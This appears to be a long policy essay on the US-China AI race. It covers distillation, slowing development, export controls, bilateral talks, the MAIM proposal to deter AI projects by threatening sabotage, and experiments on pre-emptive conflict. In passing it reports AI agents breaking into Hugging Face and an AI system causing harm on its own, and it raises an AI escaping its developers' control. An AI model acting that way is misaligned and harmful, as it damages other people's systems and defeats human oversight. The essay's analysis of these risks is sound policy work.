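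Distillation is only one way to benefit from following closely. A company a few months behind can also buy training data more cheaply, read about methods that have already worked, and perhaps steal unpublished ones. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind somebody else.

### The cost of slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. He thinks Chinese projects will pull ahead if US companies slow down by more than their lead.

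His reasoning treats China's speed as fixed, but the result changes greatly if China slows too. If the United States has a seven-month lead and halves its pace, China catches up after 14 months at full speed. If China slows to three quarters of its old pace because it has less to copy, it catches up after 28 months. If its pace also falls by half, it never catches up.

One of the two ways of slowing AI that ChinaTalk considers is to restrict what companies can use to develop it, such as computing power. This would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further improvement in AI requires multiplying the computing power used before, so a large cut in computing power slows progress less than one might expect. In IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, produces a lead of 13 months. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each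 adds about three months, and American companies that gave up half of their computing power would lose only about a quarter of that lead.

The other way is for companies to hold finished models back longer for testing. If American companies wait an extra six months, Chinese companies also wait six months longer for something new to copy, and may stay about as far behind as before. But companies could keep improving their models in private, so delaying release would do little to prevent a loss of control inside a laboratory.

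In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the few months' lead in research matters less than the American advantage in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one for the two countries as a whole. He proposes limiting how much computing power companies devote to research while letting them continue to sell and use AI.

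Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, because some steps have to wait for others, but he thinks the extra computing power still makes the American laboratory about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good AI. It could therefore divert some of its computing power to safety and still keep up.

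The United States would put the rest of its advantage into using AI. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research. If the United States has nine units and uses the same amount for research, it has 8.5 left for everything else, 17 times as much as China has left. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might cause little delay overall, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release.

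He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when American companies cannot. If the American total were divided equally among four companies, each would still have more than twice as much as all of China, but an uneven division could leave some with less. His argument also depends on keeping advanced chips out of China and on American laboratories protecting their work, but he says the laboratories are not on course to defend themselves against spies from a hostile government.

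Having many more AI systems than China is a great advantage if the two countries' systems are about equally good. Aschenbrenner's more basic objection would be that this advantage might be worth little against a superintelligence that arrived suddenly and could defeat all of them. Parrack's estimates are therefore most reassuring to people who already doubt that a short lead would be decisive.

Efforts to stop distillation complicate the argument further. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China should fall further behind at first. But Chinese companies would also become less dependent on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less. The United States might therefore gain a larger lead but lose it more quickly if it slowed down.

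### Why no lead may feel large enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody gave her a clear answer, though several said that tighter controls on chips and distillation would make them more comfortable with pacing.

She thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. People who fear losing to China look for signs that it is catching up, and they can always find some outside the measurements of the best models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its factories use most of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

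Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although people point to well-known researchers who have returned to China. Companies in both countries train their models largely on the same internet, despite worries that China has more data.

Statements by Sacks and Trump support her. Sacks thought the lead was small and concluded that the United States could not spare a month, while Trump thought it was large and concluded that the country should keep it large. If officials treat both a small lead and a large one as reasons to continue at full speed, a larger lead will not by itself produce a slowdown. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a leader who can see everyone's capabilities becomes more careful as its lead grows.

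But some of the anxiety is reasonable. DeepSeek surprised most observers in January 2025, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 surprised them again in July 2026. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk said it had shattered the "illusion" that the United States was pulling further ahead. An official who thinks defeat would be permanent has good reason to want a lead large enough to absorb such surprises. The official would still need to say how large a lead is enough, because otherwise any slowdown could be postponed indefinitely.

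### How Beijing sees the proposal

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" while they slow down, and he supports tighter restrictions on chip exports to China. From Beijing, this looks like an attempt to hold China back. The newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, as saying that AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

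Export controls create a security dilemma. They make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they also give China a reason to distrust the proposed slowdown and to build a chip industry that no foreign government can restrict. Chinese state media have a motive of their own for calling the proposal containment, because it would be awkward to admit that China's progress depends partly on American work.

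Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but rejects the idea that Chinese progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change China's policy on publishing models. But she would expect China to close itself off rather than share what had happened, judging by how it handled COVID-19.

### American policy and the talks with China

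The American government has so far asked companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AP reported would cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.)

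At a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China set up what the White House called a Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November, Bessent said he also expected the countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). It is unclear whether a separate round of expert talks took place that month.

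An incident channel could help even if neither country slows down. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, but only if they believed it, and they might not, because a deliberate attacker could also claim that the intrusion was an accident.

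The channel would need rules for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes limits harder to discuss.

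Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" to manage. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi urged Trump to work with him to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

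According to Bessent, the two presidents also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He said both that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" would begin without a person. The second version is weaker, because it would allow AI to operate alone in smaller operations. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It would be hard to verify, because an inspector who saw an officer at a control panel could not tell whether the officer was making decisions or merely approving the AI's recommendations.

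Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and that American laboratories still needed to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

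## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

The talks between Washington and Beijing have not limited how fast either country may develop AI. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, had proposed a limit that would need much less trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt is a former head of Google. Wang had published his newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War" a few weeks before the paper appeared.

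The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that if a country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will disable the project. It argues that if every government expects this, none will try, and calls the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

### How the threat is meant to work

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the sabotage proposal by arguing that a rival with superintelligence could invent weapons nobody could resist, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Fear of defeat and fear of the technology are therefore both reasons to stop a rival's project. Promises would not help, because Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

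The threat of sabotage is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. If a recursion made research ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old speed.

Rivals would respond in steps, each more severe than the last. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises most of the ladder:

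1. **Espionage** to find out what the rival is building.
2. **Covert sabotage**, such as tampering with a training run.
3. **Open cyberattacks** on the project.
4. **Physical attacks** on data centres.
5. **Wider hostilities** against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting at a low level of escalation gives the rival several chances to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss which projects they would attack, and to avoid fortifying data centres in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. In time, governments could add inspections and track the location of advanced chips. Even a country determined to race would have to divert money from research to defence, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to the others.

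### Compared with nuclear deterrence

The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The threat of sabotage differs from the threat of nuclear retaliation in almost every way.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | AI sabotage (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| **What each side threatens** | To destroy the other country | To disable an AI project, and perhaps to attack more widely |
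| **When it would act** | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **How visible the trigger is** | Radar and satellites can usually detect missiles | Much of the research happens out of sight |
| **Whether the victim can recover** | Not for a very long time, if ever | Often, by restoring saved work or rebuilding |
| **What keeps it stable** | Weapons that can survive an attack | Projects that remain open to attack |

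Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. MAD also becomes more stable when missiles are harder to destroy, but MAIM becomes less stable when data centres are harder to destroy.

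Hendrycks and Khoja think critics rely too heavily on the nuclear comparison. They argue that MAIM does not need retaliation and that sabotage can stop a project even if the victim never learns who was responsible. That is true of sabotage meant only to stop a project, but the lower steps of the ladder are also meant as warnings. A company whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its own engineers instead of recognising the warning and changing course.

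They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they call pre-emption, though "preventive attack" would be more accurate. The comparison looks less encouraging now than when they made it in September 2025, because Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites and a second, larger war has followed.

### Knowing when to act

A government that threatens to attack once its rival reaches a certain point must be able to tell when that has happened. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that either country could do this. They expected each side to watch the other with something close to paranoia, and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

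Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. If one project in twenty were about to produce superintelligence, and spies flagged 90 per cent of those projects and 10 per cent of the rest, about two in three alarms would be false.

Abecassis explains why AI is especially hard to judge from outside. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so there may be no separate project to look for. Better tools can make a model much more capable after training, in ways that surprise its own developers. And AI's share of the research grows gradually, so a country can keep taking small steps without giving its rival a clear reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues think an early form of recursion has arguably begun, because AI agents already do so much of the programming. If so, a government would have to pick the point at which to act in a process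 already under way.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also argue that a deterrent can work even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

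That example answers only part of the objection. The generals were vague about how much damage they would tolerate, but everyone would notice a national blackout. A government watching a foreign AI laboratory may not know whether anything has happened. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. Chinese models surprised most American observers in 2025 and again in 2026, even though their developers published them.

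Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but must make a believable threat to get inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, but that would be much more dangerous.

He would prefer to draw the line earlier, around the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily than a model's capabilities. But an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of AI, and governments would have to accept that delay long before they saw any clear danger.

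### What sabotage could achieve

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch training closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Attacks on hardware would be unlikely to reach all of it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines vulnerable to it. In the role-play exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

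A delay can still matter in a race. If a country is seven months ahead and sabotage delays it by eight, it falls behind. But this gives its rival a chance to win rather than getting both countries to stop. The sabotaged country would also have a strong reason to retaliate with sabotage of its own.

The threat of sabotage becomes weaker as governments value dominance more. Suppose a government would gain 100 from dominance and lose 10 if its project were sabotaged. Racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than about 91 per cent likely to succeed. If the government comes to value dominance at 1,000 because it sees no other way to survive, that threshold rises to 99 per cent. Abecassis thinks attackers would therefore have to threaten much more than the project itself, and so risk a wider war.

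Rehman and colleagues make a related objection. A threatened country loses its project whether it halts the work itself or the sabotage succeeds, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can aim their threats at the riskiest methods, above all recursion, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. A country could then give up those methods and keep the rest of its AI programme, so it would have something to lose by continuing to use them. This is their best reply here, but it works only if the rival can tell the methods apart and the country believes the rival will leave the rest alone if it complies.

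Countries might also hide their projects or spread them out. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers could put data centres underground, train one model across many sites, or move the work elsewhere after an attack. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

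Hendrycks and Khoja point out that today's largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they would be hard to bury. They say that security at most laboratories is lax and that the supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few fragile links that a powerful state could disrupt for months or years. Protecting all of this would slow a company down.

They are probably right about the near future. But a government that took the threat of attack seriously would have a strong reason to disperse its computers, as Israel's enemies did with their nuclear facilities. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that countries might agree to keep their computing power concentrated so that each project stayed exposed to attack. They might, if each feared a hidden project more than an attack, but the agreement would need a good deal of the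 trust that MAIM was supposed to replace.

### The risk of nuclear war

In 2018 the American government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders might therefore rather risk American domination than risk attacking an American AI project. They think a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Most people regard training an AI model as a normal business activity, so the attacker would also look like the aggressor.

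Hendrycks and Khoja expect that view to change. They argue that a country pursuing total dominance is the real aggressor, and that governments will come to see sabotage as self-defence once they understand what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would risk nuclear war over AI research, but they note that the United States did so over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think leaders would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI was obviously improving itself very quickly.

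Suppose that a strike on data centres would have a 50 per cent chance of ending a project for good and a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. If leaders consider nuclear war twice as bad as domination, they should strike only if they think the project has more than a 20 per cent chance of leading to domination. If they consider the two equally bad, 10 per cent is enough. (This assumes that they would do nothing else to stop the project.)

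The measures a government would most readily take are the least likely to stop a determined rival. Spying and tampering carry little risk of nuclear war, but the rival can probably recover from them. A bombing campaign might do lasting damage, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power is much harder to believe.

### Could AI undo a nuclear deterrent?

A country has less to fear from a rival's superintelligence if it is sure that its nuclear missiles would survive an attack. James Fearon doubts that AI could take this protection away in his essay "One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution", published in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He points out that other countries could take countermeasures, and that a brilliant new design would have to go through procurement and production before it could threaten anyone.

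An attacker has to destroy almost all of a country's warheads to be safe from retaliation. Suppose a country keeps 300 warheads in separate places and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average three will survive, and the chance that none survives is about 5 per cent.

That calculation assumes the attacker has to deal with the warheads one by one. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders might disable them all at once. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS analysis, Oscar Delaney replies that a country can keep this system completely disconnected from outside networks. Delaney also considers tiny drones that would block missile launchers with small explosions, but thinks dozens of warheads might remain usable.

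Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues think he uses this difficulty to discount the danger. They object that a threat that is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, is not necessarily improbable. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

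The objection is fair, but it does not show that a disarming attack is likely. Fearon's argument is strongest against methods that people have already thought of, and against any superintelligence that has to build its weapons in ordinary factories. If he is right, governments have less reason to sabotage each other's projects, and sabotage is more dangerous because the victim could still retaliate. But leaders act on what they believe about their missiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming attack could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

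### A threat that depends on belief

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper for RAND, ask what might lead a state to attack, either to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. They find that the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. They think such a war is much less likely than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do.

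These conditions resemble those in the bargaining model of war. They are all expectations, so a government can hold them whether or not superintelligence is possible. But a rival will not take a government's threats seriously if it knows that the government regards superintelligence as science fiction.

According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger remains unclear.

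Neither government seems to believe in the danger strongly enough yet. Mazarr (2026) says American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will come to expect an American superintelligence to leave China powerless, because he expects Chinese understanding of AI to improve greatly. But this is only the first step in his argument, and if three further steps were each 70 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent.

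Supporters of MAIM expect the belief that survival is at stake to spread. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay presenting the idea, predicts that MAIM will become the default "as nations wake up to this possibility". After reading Burdette and Demelash's paper, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asks in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), whether experts should tell policymakers how much AI could change the world, since leaders who believe it are more likely to start a war. He writes that most people would call it crazy to keep this from governments, but he does not think that settles the matter.

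If a government believes that the first superintelligence will decide who survives, its threats of sabotage are credible, but the same belief is also the best argument for racing. Such a government could threaten its rivals' projects or negotiate a halt, but it could also try to finish first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race also make it extremely dangerous, but a leader can accept those assumptions without agreeing that they make a race so dangerous.

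President Trump's public statements illustrate the problem. In September 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else. The slogan is close to the first premise of MAIM, and he offered it as a reason to keep going. It does not mention sabotage, though, and is weak evidence of what he would do in a crisis.

Countries with no chance of winning may be even harder to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best AI models. In the race models, a competitor with no chance of winning does best to wait, but those models don't include attacking as an option.

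### Making an attack less useful

Some of MAIM's critics at RAND want to make sabotage less useful and less tempting. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other's progress and watch it closely, so that neither feared a sudden defeat. Both would also protect and disperse their data centres and prepare their societies for attacks that use AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

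In his plan, Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small advances. He expects most of the danger to come from separate incidents, such as a terrorist designing a germ or an AI system causing harm on its own. An AI system did cause harm on its own in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and bombing a rival's data centres would not have prevented it.

If superintelligence came suddenly, through AI systems developing better AI systems, well-protected data centres would make the leader's project harder for anyone else to stop. The same protection could also shield an AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

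The two strategies also conflict. If the United States dispersed and fortified its data centres to protect itself, a Chinese government that had accepted the logic of MAIM could see this as preparation for a bid for dominance. It might then attack before the work was finished.

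## Laboratory games, surveys and role-play exercises

A Chinese government that attacked American data centres would be acting on a belief about what the United States meant to do with them. It is hard to tell from history how much difference such a belief makes by itself, because leaders who feared for their country usually did face a dangerous rival. The Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb when Truman decided in January 1950 to build one. A calmer president facing the same Soviet programme might have waited, but there is no way to test this.

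Experimenters can randomly assign people to versions of a game that differ in one respect. The economist Klaus Abbink, in a survey of conflict experiments, notes a drawback of this control: people may behave differently outside an artificial setting. The ideal experiment for our question would tell only some players that they would not survive defeat. The studies below instead change related things, such as whether a rival can attack or whether players know where a shared danger begins.

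### Striking first out of fear

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a two-player game in which neither player could profit from attacking. Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular summary, gives the rules. If neither player pressed a red button, both received 1,500 points. If one pressed it, that player lost 100 points, and the other lost 1,000 and could no longer press. The only material reason to attack was fear that the other player would attack first.

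*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), an experiment with 176 participants, found that fear led players to attack and spite did not. Either motive could have explained an attack, which hurt the victim ten times as much as the attacker. Most players struck first when they thought their opponent could attack. It made no difference whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group, although these were "minimal" groups, which experimenters form on some trivial basis.

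As in the stag hunt, the better choice depends on what the other player does. Someone who strikes in time keeps 1,400 points, while someone who waits gets 1,500 if left alone and 500 if attacked, so waiting is better only if the chance of being attacked is below 10 per cent. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the design, calls staying passive clearly the better choice. If most players attack, however, those who strike out of fear are right to do so. If the victim of an attack lost 10,000 points, any chance of attack above 1 per cent would justify striking first, but the experimenters did not test whether people respond to larger losses this way.

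Governments also differ from pairs of strangers in a laboratory game because they act as groups. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) reports three experiments with groups. In the first, a possible threat made people feel intense fear and hope but did not change how often they attacked. When the groups had leaders or could punish their members, people did tend to strike first. Fear may therefore lead a group to attack only if the group has some kind of organisation.

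*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021) came closer to a contest for survival. Two players earned money over many rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons could pay to strike, which destroyed almost all of the victim's earning power and left them unable to strike back.

A balance of power helped keep the peace in this game. Deterrence was also stronger when players could not see each other's weapons, probably because an attacker could not be sure of having more. But secrecy may encourage a build-up, as it did during the missile gap.

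More destructive weapons can also make people more careful. In the experiment reported in *The Costs of Conflict*, players bought arms and then chose repeatedly between cooperation and conflict. They cooperated nearly a third more when the damage from fighting grew with the players' arms than when it did not.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) also tested the bargaining explanation of preventive war. A rising power offered a declining power a share of the stakes, and the declining power could accept or fight. The rising power's chance of winning then increased, and the two bargained again. Preventive wars were less common when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising power could bind itself to a promise, as the theory predicts. High costs of fighting almost eliminated these wars if the first offer was generous enough.

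Communication reduced preventive wars too. This is harder to explain if players care only about money, because a breakable promise should then change nothing. Players may have disliked breaking their word, or may have expected others to dislike it. The same may not be true of governments making promises to an enemy.

### Public support for attacking first

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran survey experiments in the United States and Britain. They asked whether people would support a military strike on a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was an autocracy, and kept the rest of the description the same.

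Respondents were substantially less willing to attack the democracy, mainly because they found it less threatening and thought attacking it was less moral. They did not expect an attack on it to cost more or to be more likely to fail.

Tomz and Weeks's experiment is good evidence that beliefs about a rival's character affect support for an attack even when the weapons are the same. Lewis Strauss relied on such a belief about the Soviet government when he argued for the hydrogen bomb. The experiment is somewhat weaker evidence that perceived threat was the reason, because they randomly assigned the type of government and not the feeling of threat. People who felt threatened may have differed from the others in ways that also made them favour an attack.

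Voters may still care about losses, since the result shows only that a country's type of government did little to change the losses they expected. Expected losses might have mattered a great deal if the poll had described a rival who could destroy New York or London in return.

### A danger point that nobody can locate

In these studies the danger comes from a rival, but *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined a danger that everyone shares. Groups played a game about avoiding catastrophic climate change. The players proposed a target, made pledges and then decided how much to contribute. If total contributions fell short of a threshold, everyone suffered a loss.

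Cooperation was almost assured when players knew the threshold, and it continued when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. It collapsed when they did not know where the threshold lay.

Suppose ten players must contribute a total of £100 to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them £20. If each of the others gives £10, you do best to give £10 as well, because giving £9 would save you £1 but let the disaster happen, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. The players could still fail if they did not trust one another, because contributing is pointless when everyone else gives nothing.

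Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere between £50 and £150 with equal probability. Within that range, each extra pound lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 20p to you, so you keep the pound. It is worth £2 to the group, but everyone makes the same calculation, so nobody contributes and the disaster is certain. They would all have been better off giving £15 each and avoiding it. The uncertainty has turned a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, although the disaster is just as bad as before.

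A little uncertainty does no harm in this example, because if the possible thresholds span less than £20, each extra pound given within that range is worth more than £1 to the giver. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a prediction of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around the dividing line.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before its developers lose control of it. A company can therefore tell itself that its next model is unlikely to reach that point, while the profit from releasing it is fairly certain. In Grace's trust game, by contrast, every player knows which step brings the danger. Better knowledge of where the danger begins might increase cooperation more than further warnings about how bad the disaster would be.

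Companies or governments could agree on an artificial limit, for example on computing power, which would make violations easier to recognise. With a known natural threshold, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement". But a country that went slightly over an artificial limit would probably suffer no disaster, so the others would need inspections and penalties to deter it.

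Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge, in comments published in Environment for Development's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed*, that real negotiations are more complex than their game, but they think the basic incentive problem is the same. Players who contributed too much to preventing the disaster lost only a little money, but a country in an AI race may also fear that too much caution will lead to defeat.

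### An AI race for a prize of £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, combined safety and competition in one game. They recruited people online to play in pairs as rival technology companies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more points. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

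The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60. They were not. People who took more risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe either. The 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later, produced somewhat more Unsafe choices. (One caption in the paper has this difference the wrong way round.)

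The rules may explain much of this. A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would tie and get 59 points each. The last column of the table shows what one of them could expect to get by choosing Unsafe just once.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Expected points from one Unsafe choice |
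|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 64% | 109 |
| **60%** | 56% | 103 |
| **90%** | 56% | 99 |

The temptation to edge ahead is almost as strong at the highest level of risk as at the lowest, because even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. If a rival does the same, the advantage disappears, and both can end up taking far more risk than either intended.

Players seemed to respond to each other. In one statistical model, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed model, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions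 had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

Only the winner bore the risk in this game, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people act when they think a rival's mistake could kill them. It suggests that making an accident more damaging to the company responsible may not slow a race if a tiny lead still wins everything.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI language models, which followed very different strategies. Some could recall the rules but not keep track of the race, and their choices could change when the researchers presented the game in another form. Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as substitutes for human participants. Crisis games played between language models are likewise not evidence of what human leaders would do.

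### Playing the leaders

Unlike most laboratory games, role-play exercises let people negotiate, lie and attack. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical session had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represented the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. The teams competed to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. They chose their actions simultaneously and kept some of them secret.

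They report most of their results in words and not as counts.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| **Companies raced when all research was public** | Almost always |
| **The side in second place attacked to stop the leader** | In "quite a few" games |
| **Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI together** | In a few games, usually with at least one team cheating |
| **Someone used nuclear weapons** | In a few games |
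| **A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns** | Never |

The last result is striking because many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to, and the facilitator offered the deploying team the choice to delay in almost every game. But teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a delay might simply have meant not winning. Real companies have since held back systems less powerful than those in the game, but unlike the teams, they expect to still be operating the following year.

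We can learn little from how often players lost control of their AI, because a dice roll decided whether it was safe. The designers' assumptions affected other results too. They made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and they wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which partly explains why governments usually fell behind. The designers also ran the games and wrote the paper, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

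Most sessions took place in Britain or the United States, with groups already interested in AI. Teams playing China tended to give safety a high priority, but this mainly shows how these players imagine the Chinese government.

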